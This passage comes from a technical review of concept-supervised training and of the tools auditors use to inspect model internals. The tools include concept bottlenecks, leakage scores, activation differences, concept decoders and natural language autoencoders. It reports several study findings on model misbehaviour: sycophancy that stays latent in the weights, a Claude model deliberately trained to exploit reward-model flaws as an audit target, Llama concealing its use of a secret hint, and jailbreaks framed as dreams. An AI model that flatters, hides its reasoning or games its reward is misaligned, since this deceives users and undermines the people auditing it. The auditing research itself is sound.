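Two answers might differ only in flattery and be equally likely under the original model. If flattery adds 1 to the reward and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the flattering answer $e$ times as often as the other, or 73% of the time. Subtracting a flattery score $s$ from the reward, $r' = r - \lambda s$, can bring this back to 50%. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping. They compared it with deleting examples or tokens that express the concept, and with preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which they fit into the same scheme. All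 of these are training-only concept supervision, since nothing computes the concept score after training.

Training on Dolci had made models more willing to carry out harmful requests, partly because some chosen answers complied with requests framed as fiction. Reward shaping was the most consistent remedy across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It increased refusals of harmful requests, mostly without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The harmful requests tested count as new inputs of a known kind, because the preference data contained both harmful requests and answers to them.

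The effects also reached habits that the concept signal did not target. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit at a time, out of bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. With most methods, the other habits declined too, although the developer had not chosen them. A linear probe trained to detect one habit apparently detected a general style, so penalising its score penalised everything in that style. Scores from the autoencoder's features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall. All five habits were present in the training data, so none was an unseen behaviour.

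Narrow behaviours were harder to control. After training on Dolci, the 8-billion-parameter model praised users more for nonsensical physics ideas, wrote more of a certain kind of fan fiction, recognised more often which benchmark a question came from, and gave more invented links on sensitive topics. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. Even so, invented links remained more common than before training, according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work by the company that did it and is building the methods into a product.

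One reason for this is that a concept signal applied in one stage of training can leave what the model learned in another almost unchanged. In the fan fiction, characters pass gas in a pond and nearby fish die. Bhalla and colleagues removed matching examples from the preference data, yet training still somewhat increased the behaviour. They found many more such stories in data from an earlier stage of fine-tuning, and suggest that related examples in the preference data strengthened what the model had already learned.

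### Broken correlations

The clearest gain on this test comes from the bird models. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background, so a black-billed cuckoo might always appear on a forest path. In the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop. The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2–49.6% for the three bottleneck models. On the original photographs, the standard model made fewer mistakes than the bottleneck models.

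Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. If 20 species have black wings, black wings appear in 20 types of place. A network could still predict "black wings" from the background, but it would have to learn all 20 places, whereas wing colour is a single visual property. They caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing. If webbed feet appeared almost only in pictures with water, a label for webbed feet would do little to stop the network from relying on the water.

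These models were tested with the concept layer in place, but the benefit should survive at least one way of removing it. In the joint and sequential bird models, a single linear layer turns concept scores into species scores. If the concept scores are a linear function of the features before them, as is usual in this design, a developer can combine the two steps into one matrix. The combined model would make the same predictions on the shuffled backgrounds. Further training on the original backgrounds could undo the benefit, since it would let the background influence the output directly again.

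The evidence for concept heads is different, because Koh and colleagues did not report their multitask model's results on the shuffled backgrounds. Li and colleagues' car network had removable heads, and after training on computer-generated pictures, it did better on real photographs if it had been given concept labels at suitable depths. Moving from generated pictures to photographs is a broader change than breaking a single correlation, but the generated pictures certainly contained regularities that real photographs lack.

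### New combinations

Some language-model results on this question come from signals that the developer removed at inference. Tan and colleagues separated Spanish from capitals with prompts, and Riché and colleagues separated French from a cipher with an adapter, although each pair of traits had always occurred together in training. But the developer had to know which trait to suppress, and the training data covered both traits.

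Combining concepts seems harder, at least in the one experiment that tested it directly. Even Bing and Shao's better method only partly succeeded on combinations of review attributes that were missing from training. Their model kept its concept path at inference, so the result doesn't show what happens when that path is removed.

### Unseen behaviours

There are no results on whether training with a concept layer or a concept head carries over to behaviours not seen in training. Temporary prompts and adapters reduced emergent misalignment, and the main training examples did not contain the broad misconduct involved. But the removed signal did cover that misconduct, because the prompt named a "malicious, evil assistant" and Riché and colleagues had trained their removable adapter on malign conversations.

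A side effect found by Tang and colleagues comes closer to meeting the full definition. After they steered with a hallucination direction during training, their models refused more harmful requests, although neither the training examples nor the direction was about refusing. Concept signals that are removed after training can therefore change behaviours that nobody labelled, but no experiment has yet shown that a developer can choose the change in advance.

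One reason to expect uneven transfer is that a network can encode a concept correctly but base its output on something else. Another is that the concept units may have learned something other than what their names suggest, in which case even a model that relies on them may not behave as the developer expects.

### Leakage

A concept activation may carry information unrelated to the concept it is named for. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this leakage with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The model's concepts describe the tumour, such as its grade (how aggressive it looks), but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training may lead the model to encode signs of spread in the activation for grade.

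They measure leakage with two scores. Entropy, $H(y)$, is the uncertainty about $y$ in bits, and mutual information, $I(a,b)$, is how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. Dividing $I(a,y)$ by $H(y)$ gives $\rho(a)$, the share of the uncertainty about the answer that $a$ removes. The concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\ \rho(\hat c_i) - \rho(c_i)\big).$$

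It measures how much more the activation $\hat c_i$ reveals about the answer than the true concept $c_i$ does. The interconcept leakage score measures how much more two activations reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ \kappa(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - \kappa(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad \kappa(a,b) = \frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

Consider a task that Parisini and colleagues use, where the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. Let each concept be present half the time, independently of the other. The first concept alone then supplies 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer, or 38%. Now suppose that training produces these activations for the first concept:

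| First concept | Second concept | Answer | Activation for the first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Either | Yes | 0.9 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 |
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit always predicts its concept correctly. But its activation also completely determines the answer, so CTL is $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$. If the second unit encodes only its own concept, ICL is about 0.41, even though the true concepts are unrelated.

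An output layer could now ignore the second unit and answer "yes" whenever the first activation is above 0.25. If only the second concept is present, an expert would see 0.4 for the absent first concept and correctly change it to 0, which would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint bottlenecks on pictures of simple solid shapes, with concept-loss weights of $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the true concept values replaced the activations, the first model was as accurate as an output layer trained on true concepts, but the second fell 67 percentage points short. Over eight sets of experiments, the correlation between CTL, a leakage score, and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate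 it.

The hybrid-models paper gives a different kind of evidence that an activation's exact value matters. Its algorithm made tiny changes to bird photographs without changing any of an ordinary bottleneck's concept predictions. These edits changed the predicted species for 57.4% of the test photographs. Since only the concept activations reach the output, the species prediction must have depended on differences in the activations that were too small to change the predicted concepts.

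If a developer removes the layer, the problem remains in the weights that feed it. In the example, those weights have learned to compute the answer at least as much as to compute the first concept. Ordinary training would also have produced weights that compute the answer, so there is less reason to expect the concept label to help when the task changes. If the developer folds the layer into the next one, the output still depends on the leaked information, but there is no longer a named activation to correct.

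### Why a concept label does not keep other information out

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training loss. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not prevent it from containing other information. A unit could even encode the whole input and still have a perfect concept loss.

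Suppose the knee X-rays came from two hospitals, and patients at hospital B tended to have worse arthritis. The bone-spur unit might take these values:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| No bone spur | −2.9 | −2.1 |

The sign always correctly indicates whether a spur is present. The output layer can use the remaining difference of 0.8 to give patients from hospital B a higher grade. At a third hospital, that part of the calculation would be meaningless, although the unit might still detect spurs perfectly.

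The proposed remedy is to make each unit predictable from its concept alone. For yes-or-no concepts, let $s_j$ be $+1$ if concept $j$ is present and $-1$ if it is absent. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the unit's value $z_j$ toward 3 or $-3$. Leaving out constant factors, the loss becomes

$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - 3s_j)^2.$$

In the hospital example, the two values for a spur have penalties of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The penalty reaches zero only when both values equal 3, which removes the difference between the hospitals. Training also adds random noise to the units, which makes small remaining differences harder to use. However, a model with an incomplete list of concepts can no longer use leakage to make up for the gaps, so it may become less accurate.

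The penalty applies only to the concept units, so earlier layers can still compute which hospital an image came from. If the developer merges the concept layer into an adjacent layer, the combined weights still discard that information. But if she deletes the concept layer, connects the earlier layers to the output and retrains, the model can use the hospital again, and doing so improves its fit to the training data.

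### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can also give right answers from concepts it has learned wrongly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies this in systems where a neural network predicts concepts and a logical rule turns them into an answer. Developers usually train these systems on answers without concept labels, so the risk is greater than in an ordinary concept bottleneck.

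In one example, a self-driving car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should, so even a complete set of training examples shows no error. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then ignore pedestrians too.

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, and they show how to count the possible ones. Let $g$ be the true situation, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network reports for it, and $\beta(\cdot)$ the rule. Training on the answers alone can't rule out any $\alpha$ for which

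$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every situation } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

With two concepts there are four situations. When the road is clear and the light is not red, the network must report that neither concept is present. In each of the other three situations it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, because all of these lead to "stop". That allows $3^3 = 27$ ways of assigning concepts, and only one of them is correct. The same formula shows what additional training can do:

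| Training | Assignments that still give only right answers |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 27 |
| Different situations must get different concepts | 6 |
| The ambulance's task as well | 4 |
| Labels for red lights | 4 |
| Labels for both concepts | 1 |

Concept bottlenecks have labels for every concept, but the last row is reassuring only for situations that occur in training, because the labels cover no others. If pedestrians and red lights always occur together in training, a network that detects only red lights can predict both concepts perfectly there. It will miss a pedestrian who steps out at a green light, which is a new combination of known concepts.

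Removing the concept layer does not correct a wrongly learned concept. The car would still treat a pedestrian as a red light, and it would still pass tests of whether it stops. The mistake would appear only when a new task required the car to respond differently to the two, and by then there would be no unit labelled "red light" to help trace the cause.

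## What can an auditor still see once the concept layer is gone?

An audit here means testing both what a deployed model does and why, because a model can behave correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a self-driving car might stop for pedestrians because it classifies them as red lights.

With a concept bottleneck in place, an auditor can look up the reason. Removing the bottleneck takes away:

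- a reading for every output, such as the ten findings behind a knee grade
- a handle for interventions, such as correcting one of those findings
- proof that the output passes through the concepts, which came from the architecture itself

A concept head only ever supplied the readings, so an auditor loses less when a developer removes one. In either case the developer may have kept material that helps:

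| What the developer kept | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Concept labels | Check their quality, and fit new probes to them |
| Training logs | See how much the concept loss counted and how far it fell |
| The removed layer | Attach it to the deployed model again |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after the removal | Measure what the removal and any later training changed |

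An auditor can use the labels and logs to find out what the developer meant to teach, but not how the model now produces its output. In the cows and camels example, a log would have recorded a perfect concept loss even though the main output relied mostly on the background.

A low concept loss may not mean that the model represents the concepts. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with linear heads that had to predict which words from a chosen list were present. With 512 words on the list, the loss fell as intended, and only a newly fitted probe showed that the words could not be read from the model's activations. Most of the words were rare, so the heads could achieve a low loss by always predicting "absent". Balancing the loss between common and rare cases solved the problem.

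### Reattaching the saved layer

The removed layer is more useful to an auditor than the logs, because she can put it back and test it. Suppose the layer is linear and reads concept $j$ from the hidden state $h$ as $q_j^\top h$. She can then test it as follows.

1. Attach the saved layer to the deployed model at its old position, and record its readings on new inputs.
2. Ask people who had no part in the training labels to label these inputs, and count how often the readings are right. Include unusual combinations, such as cows in the desert.
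3. If accuracy is low, run the checkpoint from before the removal on the same inputs. Fit a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that convert the new hidden states into the old ones, $A h_{\text{new}} + b \approx h_{\text{old}}$, and apply the saved layer to the converted states.
4. Shift the concept and record how the output changes. The smallest change to the hidden state that raises the reading by $\delta$ is

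$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{u}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = A^\top q_j,$$

   where $u$ is simply $q_j$ if step 3 was unnecessary.

5. Make changes of the same length in other directions, and compare their effects.

If the developer only folded the layer into the next one, the hidden states that feed it are unchanged, so the saved layer gives exactly its old readings and step 3 is unnecessary. Further training makes the conversion necessary. Dingeto found that saved probes fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps, although the information was still there. Fitting $A$ and $b$, which requires no labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Those models were small, but Dingeto cites work by Duan that found the same drift in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

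Suppose the hidden state was $(c, 0)$, where $c$ is the concept value, and further training changed it to $(0, c)$. The saved concept layer, $q = (1, 0)^\top$, now outputs 0 for every input. Applying a matrix that swaps the two entries makes the layer work again, and the direction for changing the concept in the new hidden state becomes $u = (0, 1)^\top$.

An auditor should also fit a new probe, because a head and a model trained together may adapt to each other in ways that don't carry over to other probes. For this reason, Dingeto evaluated the Pythia models only with new probes. With 64 words on the list, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.95–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 for ordinary models. This is good evidence that concept heads can leave readable information behind in a language model. Steps 4 and 5 address whether the model uses this information.

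The usual control for step 5 is a random direction, but it can be too easy to beat. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) points out that a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions may have little effect on the later layers. Almost any real concept would then look important by comparison. The paper instead uses the difference between the model's activations at two randomly chosen positions in ordinary text. Both activations come from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies in a part of the space that the model uses.

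In the cow network, the hidden state holds the shape, $h_1 = \pm 1$, and the background, $h_2 = \pm 3$, and the output is $0.1h_1 + 0.3h_2$. For a cow on pasture, the output is 1.0. Changing the shape from cow to camel, a step of length 2, lowers the output to 0.8, which still means "cow". A step of the same length in a random direction changes the output by 0.40 on average, and one from the hidden state of an ordinary cow photograph toward that of an ordinary camel photograph changes it by 0.63. Shape therefore affects the output, but less than a random step of the same length does on average. An auditor who ran only step 4 might have counted the 0.2 change as a success.

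Even a large effect would show only that the concept matters to the output. It would not replace the lost proof, because other information could also matter. Nobody appears to have published the whole check on a model that once had a concept bottleneck.

### Deciding in advance where a concept will sit

An auditor has less to search for if the developer fixes a concept's position before training starts. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, which they presented at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 conference, do this with an extra loss on a few labelled examples. They scale each hidden state to length 1, call the result $\hat z$, and choose a direction $\hat v$ for the concept. The loss for a labelled example is

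$$1 - \hat z \cdot \hat v.$$

If $\hat v = (1,0,0,0)$, a hidden state of $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ has a loss of 0.4, and the loss is zero only when the state points in the same direction as $\hat v$. A second term, which applies to all examples and needs no labels, keeps the hidden states from crowding together.

Fraser and Wielopolski trained toy networks to compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They assigned the concept "red" to the first of those numbers, and about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to hold it there. The extra loss ends with training and leaves no head to remove, so this is training-only concept supervision, but the concept's position remains known. If a developer states that red is on the first axis, an auditor can test this by removing that axis and checking whether the network loses red and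 nothing else.

One removal method, suppression, subtracts the red component from the hidden state while the network runs. The other, deletion, sets the weights into and out of the first axis to zero. Reconstruction error was close to zero before removal, and the table gives the increase afterward.

| Colour | Suppression | Deletion | Suppression, with the axis reserved | Deletion, with the axis reserved |
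|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A network that output mid-grey for red would have an error of ¼, and one that output a random colour would have an expected error of ⅓. Red therefore seems to have been removed completely. In the first network, deletion also destroyed cyan, because the labels had pulled red onto the axis but nothing had kept other colours off it. In the second network, Fraser and Wielopolski reserved the axis by pushing every example away from it early in training, and deletion then affected only red.

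These are the best of 60 networks for each design. Across all the runs, the damage followed similarity to red less consistently for deletion ($R^2$ of 0.86 ± 0.15) than for suppression (0.95 ± 0.02). *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, says that the method has not been tried yet on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In a transformer, information about a concept might bypass the chosen position, for instance through later layers that use information from the words where the concept appeared.

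### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints are useful even when the developer has lost the concept layer or never had one. Minder and colleagues studied models that someone had fine-tuned on a narrow subject, and asked whether an auditor could identify the subject without seeing the data. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions:

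$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big).$$

The researchers inserted the difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, then looked at which words became likely. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, these included "cat" and "kitty". They also added an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice began recommending high-growth stocks.

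An auditing agent built on GPT-5 received results from activation differences for 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only talk to the models, even with 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble with the details. The agent with activation differences earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

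These traces seem to come from narrow training data. When every training example shares a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even when reading something else. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

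That limits what an auditor can expect to find after concept training. A varied training run with a concept loss applied throughout is closer to the chat case, so the difference between checkpoints may show no clear sign of the loss. Even a readable trace would show only what the training was about. An auditor would still need an intervention to learn whether the concept affects a particular answer.

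### A behaviour can disappear from tests and stay in the weights

Interventions can also uncover behaviour that ordinary tests miss. A small experiment posted on an online forum gives an example, using two training methods that don't involve a concept layer. Qwen3-8B was trained on conversations in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praised the answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model agreed with users 52% of the time in tests where their answer was wrong.

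One remedy added an inoculation prompt during fine-tuning that told the model to agree whether or not the user was right. Without the prompt, the resulting model agreed with wrong users about 5% of the time. The other remedy trained the sycophantic model to write reflections on what should matter in such an exchange, without showing it a corrected answer. That brought the rate to about 2%.

The researchers then computed a direction for sycophancy and added it at one middle layer while the models answered 100 new questions. Before the change, both repaired models agreed with wrong users 0% of the time. With the direction added at full strength, the rate rose to 46% for the model trained with the prompt and to 4% for the one trained on reflections. It stayed near 1% for a model with no fine-tuning, so the direction does not produce sycophancy in every model. The model trained with the prompt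 still contained something that the model without fine-tuning lacked, although the two looked much alike in ordinary tests.

A plain instruction to always agree with the user had a similar effect, raising sycophancy to 97% in one repaired model and 37% in the other. The 4% is less impressive than it looks because the model trained on reflections also disputed 54% of *correct* answers, compared with about 15% for the model trained with the prompt and 13% for the untrained one. It had partly learned to disagree with everyone. The experiment covers one model, one training run and one arithmetic task. The direction had much less effect two and four layers earlier, so an auditor who tried only those layers could have missed most of the effect.

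### Tools that need no concept layer

An auditor who receives nothing but the deployed weights can train a separate model to read the activations. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a concept bottleneck into that separate model. An encoder takes an activation $a$ from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, scores it against 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

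$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big).$$

A decoder, a copy of Llama with a small adapter, receives only $a'$ and a question about the model. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on generally useful information. Huang and colleagues first trained the pair on web text, with the decoder predicting the next 16 tokens of a passage from the encoded activations of the previous 16. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its users. A separate automated system described each direction.

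The decoder could report things that Llama did not. In one test, Llama had to name a very large prime number, and the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation, while the decoder tended to mention the secret hint. In another test, prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompts presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful request 50% of the time, and all other methods stayed below 30%.

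An auditor can also trace the decoder's answers to named concepts. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts referred to legal contexts. This supports the decoder's answer but doesn't test it by intervention. The decoder's account of why Llama answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 has better support. The decoder mentioned dates in about 30% of answers, and date concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier research had also found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

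The bottleneck guarantees that the decoder's answers pass through the 16 concepts, but it doesn't constrain Llama's own answers. It also loses information. Switching it off more than tripled the decoder's success on the most complicated of the trick prompts and gave the best secret-hint results, but left no concepts to trace. The concept descriptions can also be odd. For a user whom Llama took to be male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The concepts stopped becoming easier to interpret after roughly 100 million tokens of training.

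Natural language autoencoders use ordinary text as the bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under audit. One, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces

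$$\big\|h - R(V(h))\big\|^2,$$

so it needs no labels and no list of concepts. Before this stage, both copies practise on summaries written by another model, without which the text can turn into gibberish that only the reconstructor understands.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations helped researchers work out why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to that language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the user were a foreigner writing in English. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

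Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. This version had been trained on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and trained to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An auditing agent succeeded if it identified this as the cause of the odd behaviour. Agents with the tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool had not been trained on the documents about reward models either, but it was a copy of the audited model and had inherited its knowledge. The choice of layer mattered here too, as a version of the tool trained on a later layer often named individual habits but never their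 common cause.

Winning about one audit in seven is a real improvement on almost none, but an auditor can't assume the explanations are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and that longer training did not reduce these. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred at several positions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal. A good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but text can do this and still be wrong about what it describes.

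Dingeto tested an autoencoder that others had released for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. He changed specific claims in the text to false alternatives, one at a time, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction evidently depended much more on the gist of the text than on its details, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence for any single claim.

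Better training helps to some extent. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the reconstructor to predict a range of possible activations instead of one, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones near the end of training, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate. Applying the reward and penalty throughout training made the text vague instead. They also found that extended training made the tool worse at some audit tasks, such as recognising when an author wrote, even as reconstruction kept improving.

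The tool also takes too much compute to be practical on every token of a long conversation, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. However, an auditor may be able to reuse an autoencoder made for an earlier checkpoint. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that reconstruction usually remained good after light fine-tuning, though it got noticeably worse for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After heavy retraining of a Qwen model on code, the old autoencoder was useless.

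The tool was also compared with others on three Qwen models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. The other tools included activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. An auditing agent received the output of one tool at a time and described what the fine-tuning had taught.

| Tool | Average grade (1–5) |
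|---|---|
| Activation differences, as in Minder and colleagues | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Conversation with the models only | 1.80 |

The simplest of the three tools, which needs no training, did best. It requires the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, as did the other two in this test, because all three were applied to the difference between that checkpoint and the fine-tuned model.

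Auditors often want to know what would have changed a model's answer, and the explanations have been least helpful for this. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a judge could use the explanations to tell if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of their improvements to the tool raised the score. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several such tools, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. To answer questions like these, an auditor still has to edit the prompt and rerun the model.

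## What would an auditor gain if the concept layer were kept?

An auditor of an ordinary model has to find a concept before she can test it. If the developer kept the concept layer, she could look the concept up by name, read its activation and calculate what changing it would do to the output. The list of concepts limits what she could test this way, and no list covers everything a language model can write about.

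When the task is narrow, a model that works through a fixed list of concepts can come close to the accuracy of an ordinary one. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024, ICLR 2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added a concept layer to already trained language models that sort texts into categories. ChatGPT proposed between 208 and 476 concepts for each task, and another model scored how well each training text matched them. The language model learned to predict these scores, and a linear layer turned the predicted scores into an answer. On four datasets, accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of that of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

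Part of that accuracy came from a step that set a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a wrong answer, so the corrected concept labels partly revealed the right one. Without this step, accuracy was 0.9 to 5.0 points below the ordinary model's. Sun and colleagues also built a version that writes text, but a model that has to predict any word in any text needs a far longer list of concepts.

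### How Steerling-8B splits an output

Guide Labs built a list of concept labels for Steerling-8B from the same kind of data the model was trained on. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages. Software then grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe subject matter, 80 describe tone and 38 refer to demographic groups. Only 8 concern what Guide Labs classes as alignment, so an auditor looking for flattery or deception has few labels to start from.

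In a small study, people saw only the words most typical of a concept. In 55% of responses they recognised a clear idea, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, the automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, while labels written by other people averaged 3.50.

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing the next one. At each position it computes a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. One small network then computes an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each labelled concept, and another computes an activation $u_j$ for each of 101,196 unlabelled ones. Every concept has its own learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the layer computes

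$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts fail to capture. The output layer receives the sum of all three parts, so the score for a possible token $y$ splits exactly:

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y\cdot\hat{k} + W_y\cdot\hat{u} + W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The finished model uses only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones at each position. Suppose the token "lease" has a score of 5.0, of which 2.0 comes from the labelled concept "tenancy law", 0.5 from other labelled concepts, 2.0 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The auditor can calculate, without running the model again, that setting "tenancy law" to zero in this layer and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by exactly 2.0.

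However, the exact split does not show that the concepts matter. The residual is defined as the remainder, so the three parts always add up to $h$, and the output layer receives the same numbers as it would with no concept layer. If someone replaced the vector for "tenancy law" with a random one, the residual would change to make up the difference and the score would still be 5.0. Steerling therefore has a concept layer with a side channel, not a full concept bottleneck. The split also explains only the last step. The 32 layers that compute $h$ work as they do in other language models, so an auditor who asks *why* "tenancy law" was active needs the same tools as for an ordinary model.

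### The unlabelled concepts

Guide Labs measures how much of each score comes from the concepts and how much from the residual, ignoring signs. The concepts' share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a shorter second stage and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. This share includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so in the "lease" example it would be 90%, although only half of the score comes from labelled concepts.

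The unlabeled parts are there because the model needs them. When Guide Labs trained a smaller model with no residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. However, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, reports that dropping the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training had sometimes dropped the residual at random, which may have taught the model to work without it.

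Because the residual holds so little, most of what the labels miss has to go into the unlabelled concepts, which make up three quarters of the units. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; updated by the company in 2026), an essay by Guide Labs' chief executive, lists British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding among the things these concepts turned out to represent. People had to work out these meanings after training, as they would for features of an ordinary model. The layer does make the search easier, because each unit has a fixed vector whose effect on every token is known.

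### True concept values in training

Steerling keeps its concept layer, but its training also used the true labels, which are absent at inference. In a technique called teacher forcing, training sometimes replaced the predicted part $\hat{k}$ with one computed from those labels. The probability of replacement started at 1, fell to 0.5 by the middle of the main training run, and was lowered to zero in the second stage, so the finished model relies entirely on its own predictions.

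Guide Labs used true concept values during training to limit leakage. The vector for "tenancy law" then enters the sum only in passages with that label, which should tie the vector to the words in those passages.

An experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models supports this. In one run the probability fell from 1 to 0.5 and stayed there, and in the other it fell to zero. Guide Labs took the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well they matched the concept's label. The average rating rose to about 3.7 in the run where the probability stayed at 0.5, but stalled near 2.6 in the run where it fell to zero. The two models did equally well at predicting text and on the benchmarks.

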